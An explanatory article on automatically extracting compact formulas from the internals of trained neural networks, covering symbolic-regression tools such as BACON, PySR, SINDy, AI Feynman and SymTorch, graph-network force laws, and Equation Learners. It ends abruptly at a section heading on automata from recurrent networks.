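# Automated extraction of compact quantitative laws from neural network internals

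## What a law inside a neural network is, and how a search finds one

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts little by little, over many examples, until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes the weights by hand and a large network has billions of them, the people who train a network often know quite well what it can do but know very little about the calculation it performs.

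A *law* inside a neural network is a short formula or program that describes how one quantity inside the network depends on others, and that a person can read and check. To find one automatically, a researcher records the numbers that a trained network computes as it turns an input into an output, and gives them to a program that searches for a short formula relating some of those numbers to others. These search programs come from the sciences, where people built them to find equations in laboratory measurements and astronomical tables. Researchers disagree about how many networks contain laws short enough to find, and about how much a well-fitting formula proves.

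### Layers, activations and components

A network does its arithmetic in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, mixes them using its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists, called activations, change with every input. If a researcher runs the network on 10,000 inputs and records the 100 activations that one layer puts out each time, the result is a table of 10,000 rows and 100 columns, which a formula search can use as its data.

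A component is any part of the network with its own inputs and outputs, such as a layer, a group of layers, or a function the network applies repeatedly. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) uses graph networks, which suit systems of interacting objects such as planets or charged particles. For each pair of particles, a component called the message function takes the properties of both (position, mass, charge) and returns a list of numbers, the message. The network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and another component uses the sum to predict that particle's acceleration. The message function is in effect a small network inside the larger one, and a researcher can study it by itself.

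Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time. They also keep a hidden state, which is a list of activations carried from each step to the next as a memory of what came before.

The most direct thing to extract is a component's input-output function. The current tool for running the search on network components is *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), which treats a component as a mapping from one list of numbers to another. Tan et al. run the network on sample data, record the component's inputs and outputs, and fit a separate formula to each output number. The formula's variables are whatever the component receives. In a message function, these are masses and positions, so a physicist may be able to make sense of the formula. In the middle of a language model, they are activations without names, and even an accurate formula may tell a reader little.

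A researcher can also look for a relation between an activation and a quantity that is already known. Cranmer and colleagues simulated their particles, so they knew the true force between every pair, and they checked whether the messages were weighted sums of the force's components. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the weighted sum explained essentially all the variation in the messages (R² = 1.000) when training encouraged compact messages, and almost none (R² = 0.032) when it did not. Such a relation identifies what an activation tracks, but not how the network computes the activation or whether any later layer uses it.

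A recurrent network also has an update rule for its hidden state, a formula that gives the next state from the present one and the new input: $h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x_k)$. In *Discovering governing equations from data*, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) write physical systems in nearly the same form, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$, so methods built to find equations of motion should in principle carry over. But small errors in an update rule can grow, because each one is fed back in as input. If the errors multiply, a formula that overstates the state by one per cent at every step is off by a factor of 2.7 after a hundred steps.

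### Where law-finding programs came from

Scientists first searched for formulas by hand. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) recounts that Johannes Kepler worked on the orbit of Mars for four years and made about 40 failed attempts before he tried an ellipse. The best-known early program to automate this search was BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw developed at Carnegie-Mellon University.

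Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe how BACON worked. It varied one quantity at a time while holding the others constant, and looked for anything that stayed the same or changed along a straight line. When two quantities rose together steadily, it tried their ratio, and when one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. It then treated the result as a new variable. These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which links a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the length of its year (P). In units where Earth's values are 1, Earth, Mars and Jupiter have distances of 1, 1.524 and 5.203 and years of 1, 1.881 and 11.862. D and P rise together, so the first step is their ratio, D/P, which is 1, 0.81 and 0.44. This ratio falls as D rises, so the next step is the product of the two, D²/P, which is 1, 1.23 and 2.28. D²/P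 rises as D/P falls, so the last step is to multiply them. The result, D³/P², is 1.00 for all three planets, as Kepler's law states.

BACON could also propose a property that nobody had measured. Given data on the final temperature of mixed liquids, it found a formula that worked for water with water but failed when mercury replaced the water. It then assigned each substance a new number and solved for it. This number was the substance's specific heat, a property the chemist Joseph Black had named in the eighteenth century.

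These results depended on giving BACON the relevant variables and little else, and it reportedly had only a modest ability to ignore noise. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the planets' distances and periods without being told what the numbers stood for, and four of them found Kepler's law. A good part of the historical difficulty therefore probably lay in arriving at those two variables, and nobody has identified the right variables inside a neural network.

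Later programs replaced BACON's rules of thumb with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary formulas and select the best ones. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published the approach behind the program Eureqa in 2009. It recovered differential equations from measurements of moving systems, and Brunton and colleagues explain that it weighed each equation's accuracy against its number of terms. They add that the search takes a lot of computation, scales badly to large systems, and can fit noise unless the user guards against it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, Cranmer (2023) writes that Eureqa and similar tools first made the method practical on noisy, real-world data. Eureqa is now proprietary software that few scientists use. PySR, an open-source package that Cranmer first released in 2020, does much the same job, and SymTorch uses it to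 run its searches.

### How PySR searches

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, say y = ax + b, and finds the best a and b. Symbolic regression searches over the form as well as the constants. No method can try every formula, because real-valued constants make the number of formulas infinite. Even without them, an alphabet of s symbols gives sⁿ strings of length n, and Udrescu and Tegmark point out that testing all the strings in order of length could take longer than the age of the universe.

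PySR represents each formula as a tree and measures its complexity by counting the nodes. The tree for 3.2 + x has the plus sign at the top and 3.2 and x on branches below it, so the formula has complexity 3. The formula 2.5 × m/(r × r) has complexity 7 because it contains two multiplications, one division, the constant, one m and two r's.

The search begins with random small formulas, divided into populations that then evolve separately through a repeated cycle. Cranmer's 2023 description has 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each, while PySR's current documentation, *API Reference*, lists defaults of 31 populations of 27 formulas each.

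1. PySR draws a handful of formulas at random from one population (12 in the 2023 version, 15 now) and holds a tournament among them. The formula with the best fitness usually wins, but with a small probability it drops out and the runner-up gets its chance. The occasional upset keeps some variety in the population.
2. PySR copies the winner and mutates the copy. A mutation may rescale a constant, swap a plus for a times, add a node, or cut a branch down to a single variable. Once in a while PySR instead crosses two winners, which exchange branches: x × (y + 2) and z / sin(y) become x × sin(y) and z / (y + 2).
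3. The new formula takes the place of the oldest one in the population. Replacing the worst would seem more natural, but Cranmer adopted the age rule because earlier work had found that it stops a population from settling too soon on one kind of formula.
4. After many such rounds PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser.
5. Some formulas migrate to other populations, and the cycle begins again.

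Fitting the constants matters because a formula with the right form but a badly wrong constant can fit worse than a formula with the wrong form. Without tuning, it would lose its tournaments and disappear. The search delays simplification because it can remove terms that are still useful for mutation. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, so simplifying it immediately would delete it, but one more mutation can turn it into x × x − x × y, which may fit the data well.

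PySR also counts how many formulas of each complexity it has seen recently and penalises the overrepresented complexities, so that the search keeps exploring both simple and complex formulas. Throughout the run, it records the most accurate formula found at each complexity. Removing every formula that a simpler one equals or beats in accuracy leaves the Pareto front, where each increase in complexity improves accuracy. Because much of the search is random, two runs on the same data can return different fronts unless the user fixes the random seed and turns off parallel processing.

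### Choosing one formula from the front

A front may hold a dozen formulas, and a researcher usually wants one. The longest always fits best, but its last few terms may only be chasing noise. The usual way to choose is a selection score, which Cranmer and colleagues had already used with Eureqa in 2020. For formula j on the front,

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j / \text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

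where the loss is the average error of the fit and j−1 is the next shorter formula on the front. The score is the drop in log error per added unit of complexity. Suppose a search returns four formulas:

| Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

Going from size 3 to size 5 adds two nodes and cuts the loss by a factor of 50. The logarithm of the loss therefore falls by −log(0.01/0.5)/2 ≈ 1.96 per added node. Going from size 5 to size 9 adds four nodes but lowers the loss by only a tenth, so the formula of size 5 is clearly the better choice.

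PySR's default rule picks the highest-scoring formula from those whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest on the front. Here the cutoff is 0.0135, so the size-5 formula, with a loss of 0.01, qualifies. If the longest formula had reached a loss of 0.005, the cutoff would have fallen to 0.0075, and PySR would have chosen the size-9 formula despite its far lower score. The choice also depends on how the user measures complexity. By default, SymTorch counts a sine or an exponential as three units and a plus as one, so a formula with a sine needs a larger drop in error to score as well. With different weights, the same search on the same data could lead to a different choice.

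### Fixed libraries and decomposition

Genetic search is one of several approaches. Another is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), introduced by Brunton and colleagues, which picks the few terms needed to fit the data from a library of candidates instead of evolving formulas. The user writes the library in advance, and it might contain every product of the variables up to some power. SINDy assumes that the equation is a weighted sum of library terms and that most of the weights are zero.

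Brunton and colleagues demonstrated this on the Lorenz system, three equations in x, y and z known for producing chaotic motion. A library of all terms up to second order has ten entries: a constant, the three variables, their three squares and their three pairwise products. The three equations therefore have 30 possible weights, of which only seven are nonzero in the true system. SINDy first fits all 30 by least squares, the standard method for fitting weighted sums. It then sets every weight below a chosen cutoff to zero, refits the remaining weights, and repeats until the set of remaining terms stops changing, which takes only a few rounds. To choose the cutoff, they suggest holding out some data and looking for the bend in the curve of accuracy against number of terms, past which more terms improve accuracy only slightly.

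This method is fast and simple, but *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) gives two conditions for it to work. The measurements must include the variables that drive the system, and the library must contain the terms needed to express the law. A library can express a law such as x/(y + 2.7), where the constant in the denominator is unknown beforehand, only if it already contains that exact fraction.

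Udrescu and Tegmark took another route with their program AI Feynman, which breaks a hard problem into easy ones. Their example is Newton's law of gravitation with nine input variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. The program first uses the physical units of the variables to combine them into six quantities without units. It then tests for symmetries. If adding the same amount to two coordinates never changes the result, only their difference matters, and one variable can go. Two such symmetries leave four variables. Next comes a test of whether the function splits into factors with no variables in common. If a function of two variables does so, it has the form g(x) × h(y), and then

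$$f(x, y) \times f(a, b) = f(x, b) \times f(a, y)$$

for any fixed values a and b, because both sides multiply out to the same four factors. The program checks how nearly this holds across the data. Gravitation passes, the problem falls into two parts, and fitting polynomials solves both. For pieces that resist polynomials, the program tries every formula in order of length, which is feasible because the pieces are small.

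These tests need values of the function at points that are not in the data table, so AI Feynman trains a neural network on the table and uses it to estimate those values. The method does not examine how the network works inside.

AI Feynman solved all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, where the best earlier software solved 71. Cranmer objects that such tests overstate the programs' ability, because they supply physical constants that a scientist would have had to discover along with the equation. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) returns a whole Pareto front and tolerates far more noise. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), which applies the method to the moon's motion, still lists reliance on experts as a limit of automated symbolic regression, especially for choosing coordinates. These programs search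 much better than BACON, but like BACON they need someone to decide what to measure.

### A law of the network and a law of the world

A formula extracted from the activations of a network trained on planetary data may describe what the network computes, how planets move, or both. Either claim can be true without the other, but people easily confuse them.

Tan and colleagues give a clear case in arithmetic. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and ran PySR on its answers. The formula with the best score was

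$$x_1 \left( x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3 \sin(x_0)} \right)$$

which is the correct product plus an error that wobbles with the first number. For 200 times 300 it gives about 60,010. As a statement about multiplication this is false. As a statement about Llama it might be true, because the model does make mistakes and the formula is an attempt to capture them. Whether the sine reflects anything real in the model is harder to say. The plain product was also on the Pareto front, and the score passed over it.

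A formula can also predict unfamiliar data more accurately than the network it was extracted from. Held-out data are data that a researcher uses neither to fit a formula nor to choose it, so they can be used to test whether the formula has captured a pattern or only memorised its examples. Out-of-distribution data are held-out data with inputs of a kind, range or combination that the fitting data lacked. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict how much denser clumps of simulated dark matter are than their surroundings, and held out the densest fifth of the clumps. On the training clumps, the network's average error was 0.063, against 0.081 for the formula extracted from it. On the held-out dense clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

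Cranmer and colleagues fairly present the formula's lower error in predicting the simulation's dense clumps as a success. But its error differed too much from the network's for the two to have been giving the same answers, so the formula had stopped describing the network there. It did better partly because they fitted its final constants to the simulation data rather than to the network's activations. Comparing a formula with the world is the right test for a law of the world, but anyone who wants to know what the network does has to compare the formula with the network, including the network's mistakes.

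Langley and Zytkow distinguish laws that describe from theories that explain, though they allow that the difference is one of degree. For example, the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and the kinetic theory explains that relation through the collisions of molecules. A formula that fits an activation, even perfectly, is closer to a description than an explanation. The activation may track a quantity faithfully and still have no effect on the network's output.

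Researchers can test whether a network uses the activations a formula describes by intervening, which means deliberately changing an activation to see how the output changes. The crudest intervention sets the activation to zero, and a more informative one replaces it with an activation recorded on another input. Suppose a network adds two numbers, and a researcher suspects that one group of activations holds the first number. She runs the network on 3 + 5 and records those activations. Then she runs it on 7 + 2 and, partway through, replaces the same activations with the recorded ones. If they do hold the first number, and the later layers read it from there, the output should change from 9 to 5, because the network is now adding 3 and 2. If the output stays at 9, the later layers must get the first number from somewhere else, however well a formula fits the activations she changed.

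## Exact laws from networks built with separate parts

The best evidence that people can extract exact laws comes from networks designed with separate parts that each do one job. Supporters of this approach argue that a formula search becomes much harder with many variables, and that an ordinary network can spread one function over many parts, so that no single part computes anything recognisable. But if the designer divides the network where the real system divides, training should push each part towards a function short enough for a search to find. Researchers call such a built-in tendency towards some kinds of function an *inductive bias*.

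Cranmer and colleagues chose graph networks because they divide a problem much as Newtonian mechanics does. In mechanics, the particles in each pair exert forces on each other, the forces on a particle add up, and their sum divided by its mass gives its acceleration. A graph network's message function (also called the edge function) corresponds to the force between a pair, and its node function, which turns the summed messages into an acceleration, corresponds to the division by mass. Some graph networks also have a global function, which combines everything into one property of the whole system, such as its energy. Only the layout resembles mechanics, because each function is a small neural network and nothing in the design requires a message to be a force.

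### Particles with known forces

The experiments used simulated particles under six kinds of force: an attraction that falls off as 1/r, where r is the distance between particles; a 1/r² attraction, like gravity; the force between electric charges; springs; springs with friction; and a force that is zero until two particles are more than two units apart. The simulations had four or eight particles in two or three dimensions. The network received each particle's mass, charge, position and velocity, and training compared its output only with the true accelerations, not with the forces.

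Cranmer and colleagues suspected that the size of the message would decide whether anyone could read it, so they trained each network in four ways:

- In the standard version, a message has 100 components and no restrictions.
- In the bottleneck version, a message has only as many components as the space has dimensions, two or three.
- In the L1 version, a message has 100 components, but training adds a penalty proportional to their average absolute size. A component that does not improve the predictions shrinks towards zero.
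- In the KL version, each of the 100 components is a random draw from a bell curve, and the message function sets the curve's centre and width. The penalty, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the curve departs from a standard one. A component that keeps the standard curve costs nothing and carries no information.

### Why a small message should match the force

A short argument explains why the bottleneck ought to work. Ignore mass, and suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. Call the node function φ, the forces from two neighbours f₁ and f₂, and the corresponding messages e₁ and e₂. If only the first neighbour is present, φ(e₁) must equal f₁. If only the second is present, φ(e₂) must equal f₂. When both are present, the network adds the messages before passing them on, so φ(e₁ + e₂) must equal f₁ + f₂. Therefore

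$$\varphi(e_1 + e_2) = \varphi(e_1) + \varphi(e_2)$$

and a continuous function with this property can only multiply its inputs by fixed weights and add them up. In other words, φ is linear. If the message has exactly as many components as the force, φ can also be run backwards, because it has to produce every possible force from that many numbers. Each message component must then be a weighted sum of the force's components. In two dimensions, one component might be 0.6 times the horizontal force plus 1.4 times the vertical force.

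Cranmer and colleagues often call the messages rotations of the true force, but their argument equally allows stretching and skewing, and their test accepts any weighted sum of the force's components.

With 100 components, the argument supports a much weaker conclusion. In two dimensions, φ needs only two combinations of the 100 numbers, so the other 98 can take any values. The L1 and KL penalties are meant to eliminate these unused combinations without specifying how many components to keep.

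They tested the argument by running their weighted-sum check on the two or three message components that varied most (or, for KL, those with the largest divergence). The table lists the R² for each force and training method.

| Force and dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
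| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

The bottleneck works as predicted for every force in the table. L1 does as well for springs and both attractions, but for charges it does no better than the standard network, and Cranmer and colleagues do not explain why. Poor training is unlikely to be the reason, because the L1 network had the lowest prediction error of the four on charges in three dimensions, 0.94 against 0.99 for the bottleneck and 1.2 for the standard network. Its largest messages still had almost no linear relation to the force, so good predictions do not show that a network's messages are readable.

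### From messages to formulas

A weighted sum can only show that messages match a force the researcher already knows. To find a force law without that knowledge, Cranmer and colleagues recorded 5,000 examples of the largest message component and gave them to Eureqa. They calculated the displacements between the two particles, Δx and Δy, and the distance r, and supplied these instead of the raw positions, so the search began with variables a physicist would have chosen.

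The spring in two dimensions shows what success looks like. The simulated springs have a natural length of 1, so each pulls with a strength proportional to r − 1 along the line between its two particles. A message component should therefore have the form

$$(a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right) + c$$

for some constants a, b and c. From the L1 network, Eureqa returned a formula that, with its terms regrouped, is

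$$0.60\,\Delta x\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right) + \Delta y\left(1.36 - \frac{1.37}{r}\right) - 0.0025$$

This is the expected form, with a = 0.60, b ≈ 1.36 and c close to zero. For the force that switches on at a certain distance, the search found a formula containing the condition "if r > 2", which has the correct threshold.

To compare the training methods fairly, they repeated the searches using PySR with the same settings on the eight simulations in the table. PySR recovered the right form of the force law from all eight bottleneck networks, six of the L1 networks (all but those trained on charges), four of the KL networks and none of the standard ones. For a standard network trained on the 1/r force in three dimensions, it returned a formula whose value jumps when Δz changes sign, which a 1/r force does not do. The outcome also depended on the search. From the KL network for springs in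 three dimensions, Eureqa returned 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which omits distance, yet the PySR comparison lists KL training on that simulation as a success.

A formula with "the right form" can still be a fairly rough fit. These are the longer formulas on the Pareto front for the 1/r² force in two dimensions, where m₂ is the mass of the particle sending the message. The scores are calculated from the published errors.

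| Complexity | Formula | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy / r² | 913.8 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy / r³ | 160.3 | 0.44 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy) / r³ | 131.4 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy) / r³ | 69.4 | 0.32 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy) / r³ | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy) / r³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy) / r³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

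The expected form is m₂ times a weighted sum of Δx and Δy, divided by r³. The force falls off as 1/r², and dividing the displacement by r to get a direction adds another factor of 1/r. The formula of complexity 12 has the highest score and has this form, but it omits the Δx term and its error is nearly nine times that of the formula of complexity 20. PySR's current default rule, which has a cutoff on error, would pick the formula of complexity 20 from the same list. A physicist would learn the same law from either formula, but the longer one is much better for someone who wants to know what the network computes.

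### Why two small searches are easier than one large one

The network's main contribution is to split the search. Cranmer and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity z that depends on a series of 100 measurements, each with five variables:

$$z = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100} g(x_j)\Big)$$

Suppose a search has to consider a billion (10⁹) formulas to find f and another billion to find g. A search on the raw data can test a guess at g only together with a guess at f, so it has to consider 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained network with the same structure provides the inputs and outputs of f and g separately, so the search can find them one at a time and consider only two billion formulas in total. At a million formulas a second, that takes a little over half an hour, while the joint search would take about 32,000 years. Real programs do not try every formula, so these figures only illustrate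 the scale of the difference.

They also ran Eureqa directly on the data for six particles under a 1/r² force, without a network. The search converged on a formula that fitted badly and made no physical sense. Its expression for the acceleration of particle 2 used the positions of particles 1, 4 and 6 but not the position of particle 2 itself. So Eureqa alone does not account for the success of the main experiments.

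A variant called the flattened Hamiltonian graph network divides the same problem using energy instead of force. One function gives an energy for each pair of particles, another gives an energy for each particle by itself, and the network adds them all up. Standard equations of mechanics then turn the total energy into motion. Energy is a single number, so the message has one component by design and needs no penalty. For charged particles, on which L1 had failed, the search found the correct law, a pair energy of 0.0019q₁q₂/r, where q₁ and q₂ are the charges. The result also included terms that do not depend on position and so do not affect the motion.

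### A formula for dark matter

The researchers knew the answer in advance in all of these tests, but not in the dark-matter problem. The data for that problem came from a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The task was to use the properties of each halo and its neighbours to predict the halo's overdensity, which is how much denser matter is there than average. The network passed messages between halos up to 50 distance units apart (a unit is about three million light years).

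Nobody knew how many components the messages needed. After training with the L1 penalty, one component varied noticeably and the other 99 stayed almost constant. Cranmer and colleagues fitted formulas to that component and to the node function, joined the two, and refitted the constants to the simulation data. The result was

$$\hat{\delta}_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, d_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

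where δ̂ᵢ is the predicted overdensity of halo i, M is a halo's mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. The average error was 0.0882. A formula that cosmologists might design by hand, which adds up the mass within 20 distance units and adjusts for the halo's own mass, had an error of 0.121. Predicting the same value for every halo gave 0.421.

With its fitted constants, the extracted formula, like the hand-designed one, adds up the neighbours within a radius, though its cutoff is slightly gradual. C₇ is about 20, so distance hardly matters within that radius, but beyond it, doubling the distance cuts a neighbour's contribution by a factor of about a million. The main difference is that the halo's own mass weakens the effect of the surroundings in the extracted formula but strengthens it in the hand-designed one. The extracted formula also has seven adjustable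 constants rather than three, which may explain part of its advantage.

A second search, run without any masses, produced a formula of similar form that used the relative speeds of halos in place of their masses. Its error was 0.120, about the same as the hand-designed formula's, and it could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly than masses.

To test the formula on unfamiliar data, Cranmer and colleagues repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, those with an overdensity above 1. The search returned the same form with similar constants; C₂ went from 3.80 to 3.77 and C₇ from 20.3 to 21.3. The formula then predicted the excluded halos better than the network did, so it is probably more than a summary of the training data. This supports a claim about the world, or at least the simulated one, but not about the network.

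### The same method as a general tool

For several years, anyone who wanted to repeat this procedure on another network had to write much of the code themselves. Tan and colleagues automated it with SymTorch. The user only has to wrap a component in code that handles the recording and the search. SymTorch can also replace the component with the formulas and switch back, so a researcher can compare the whole network's behaviour with and without them. Training can continue with the formulas in place, because the rest of the network can still adjust to them.

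Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions with four of the forces and added a fifth training method, pruning. Pruning starts with a large message and, as training proceeds, switches off the components that vary least over about 10,000 sample inputs, until two are left. The table compares how often the searches found the right form in the two sets of experiments. The 2020 figures count one message component per simulation, and the 2026 figures count both components for each of the four forces.

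| Training method | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| KL | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Pruning | not tried | 8 of 8 |

The bottleneck succeeded every time in both 2020 and 2026, which is reassuring. The agreement for KL is weaker than it looks, because KL succeeded with the 1/r force and failed with 1/r² in 2020, and the reverse happened in 2026. The 2026 count is also generous because it includes both components of the standard spring network, although both formulas contain only Δy and so omit the horizontal part of the force.

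Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to get the benefits of a bottleneck without knowing the system's dimension beforehand. This would help because for most networks nobody knows how many numbers a component needs to pass on. However, they describe pruning until the message matches the system's dimension, and they don't explain how to decide when to stop if that dimension is unknown. The L1 result on dark matter is better evidence that training can find the number without it being specified beforehand.

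Even a perfectly recovered formula may not be the force law itself. From the pruned network for the 1/r² force, PySR found a message proportional to m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³. The true force is also proportional to m₁, the mass of the receiving particle. The node function would have to divide that force by m₁ to get an acceleration, so the network can instead leave m₁ out of the message and skip the division. Both arrangements give identical predictions, so the training data cannot distinguish them. Here the message is an acceleration, and interpreting it as a force would be slightly wrong.

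### Solutions from networks that know the equation

Tan and colleagues also applied SymTorch to *physics-informed networks*. These are penalised during training for violating a known differential equation as well as for errors on the data, so they can fill in the gaps between very few measurements. The three networks had only ten data points each. One learned how heat spreads along a rod, another how a wave moves, and the third how an oscillator gradually comes to rest. Tan and colleagues sampled each trained network at 5,000 points and searched for a formula for its output.

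| System | True solution | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The heat and wave formulas are correct to within about half a per cent in every constant. The oscillator formula omits the small delay of 0.100 and partly compensates with a slightly slower oscillation. The reported formula for each system has complexity 13. Under the paper's weights, the true heat and wave solutions have exactly that complexity, but including the oscillator's delay would take at least two more nodes.

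These results are a good check that a search can extract a clean function from a network, but they are weaker as examples of discovery because each network was given its differential equation from the start. For the heat and wave problems, the equation lacked only one constant, and training enforced the starting and boundary conditions. Together, the equation and these conditions left very little freedom in the solution. For the oscillator, even the constants were built in. The search added a compact expression for a solution that the network had computed numerically.

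Tan and colleagues expect a network without a suitable inductive bias to spread fragments of one function over several components, and they warn that the search becomes harder with every added variable. They have also tried SymTorch on less convenient targets, including the layers of a language model, but the exact laws come from networks whose designers already knew roughly how the problem divides into parts.

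### Networks whose parts are formulas

A formula fitted to a component of a network always leaves some gap between the two. One way to close this gap is to build the network out of formulas. Martius and Lampert (2016) introduced a network of this kind, the Equation Learner, in *Extrapolation and learning equations*. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, as in any network. An ordinary network then applies the same simple function to every sum, but the Equation Learner applies a sine to some and a cosine to others, leaves others unchanged, and multiplies some together in pairs. It also has units that apply the S-shaped function of older neural networks, though training usually switched these off in the paper's experiments. Once training has set most of the weights to zero, a person can write out what is left of the network as an equation, which therefore describes the network exactly.

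Penalizing large weights from the start of training pushes weights to zero, but a weight that reaches zero early usually stays there even if the right formula needs it. Martius and Lampert therefore train without a penalty for the first quarter of the run and then add one. For the last twentieth, they remove the penalty, fix every weight smaller than 0.001 at zero, and keep training the others to correct their values, which the penalty has made too small.

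One test of the Equation Learner used a pendulum. The training data were 1,000 slightly noisy points with angles and speeds between −2 and 2, and the test data extended to −4 and 4. Within the training range, an ordinary network and a standard statistical method both predicted as well as the Equation Learner, with errors about as small as the noise. Far outside that range, both failed badly, but the Equation Learner had found the sine in the pendulum's equation and stayed accurate.

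Accuracy within the training range is therefore a poor guide for choosing among several trained networks. For example, cos(x) and 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 are almost the same near zero. Martius and Lampert rank the networks by error and by the number of units still active, then choose the one with the best combined ranking, assuming that the simplest adequate formula is the true one.

The original version had no division, so it could not exactly represent a force that falls off as 1/r². *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) introduced a successor, EQL÷, that includes division.

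An Equation Learner can also sit inside a larger network. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, gave a combined network pairs of images of handwritten digits and trained it to output their sum. An ordinary image network turned each image into a single number z, and an Equation Learner combined the two. Nobody labelled the individual digits. The equation that came out was

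$$\hat{y} = -1.809z_1 - 1.802z_2 + 9$$

which does not look like addition. But when Kim and colleagues compared z with the true digits, they found that the digit was about −1.788z + 4.519. Adding two such expressions gives −1.788z₁ − 1.788z₂ + 9.04, nearly the same equation. So the network does add, but in units of its own, and a reader can see this only after working out what z stands for.

They then trained the network only on pairs with sums below 15 and tested it on sums of 15 or more. The Equation Learner's accuracy fell from 92 to 87 per cent. With an ordinary network in its place, accuracy fell from 93 to 0.8 per cent. The ordinary network had learned to add only over the range it was trained on. Unfamiliar images cannot explain the drop, because the image network's training data included every digit from 0 to 9.

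The main weakness of the Equation Learner is that training often produces the wrong formula. Kim and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of several simple functions, with two ways of forcing weights to zero. With their main method, the network found x² in 60 per cent of trials, x³ in 30 per cent, and exp(−x²) in only 5 per cent. The other method did better on most functions but found x³ in just 5 per cent of trials. They argue that one success is enough, because researchers can identify the correct formula by testing all the candidates over a wider range of inputs, where its error is often orders of magnitude smaller. A researcher without data from that wider range still has to choose by simplicity.

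*Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* avoid the fixed menu of functions. Every connection carries its own adjustable curve, which turns one number into another, and the units only add up what reaches them. The name comes from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold: any continuous function of several variables, over a bounded range, can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. Multiplication, for example, needs only sums and squares:

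$$xy = \frac{(x + y)^2 - (x - y)^2}{4}$$

A researcher can plot each curve in a trained network and, if it looks like a parabola or a sine, replace it with that function. If she can do this for every curve, she has a formula for the whole network.

A researcher still has to find a formula for the plotted curve, and more than one may fit. Training shapes the curve only over the range of numbers that pass through the connection, and over a short range quite different functions can look alike. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the parabola 1 − x²/2 stays within 0.003 of cos(x), so a researcher could reasonably choose either. But at x = 3 the parabola gives −3.5 and the cosine gives −0.99.

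## Whole programs recovered from small networks

The ambiguity of a plotted curve matters much less when a network works with a limited set of distinct values. If its hidden state takes only four values, a researcher can list everything the network can do next in a small table and check whether a formula reproduces it exactly. Tasks on letters, bits and whole numbers are the natural place to look for such networks.

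A table of this kind describes a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each 1 switches it to the other state, and each 0 leaves the state unchanged.

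### Automata from recurrent networks

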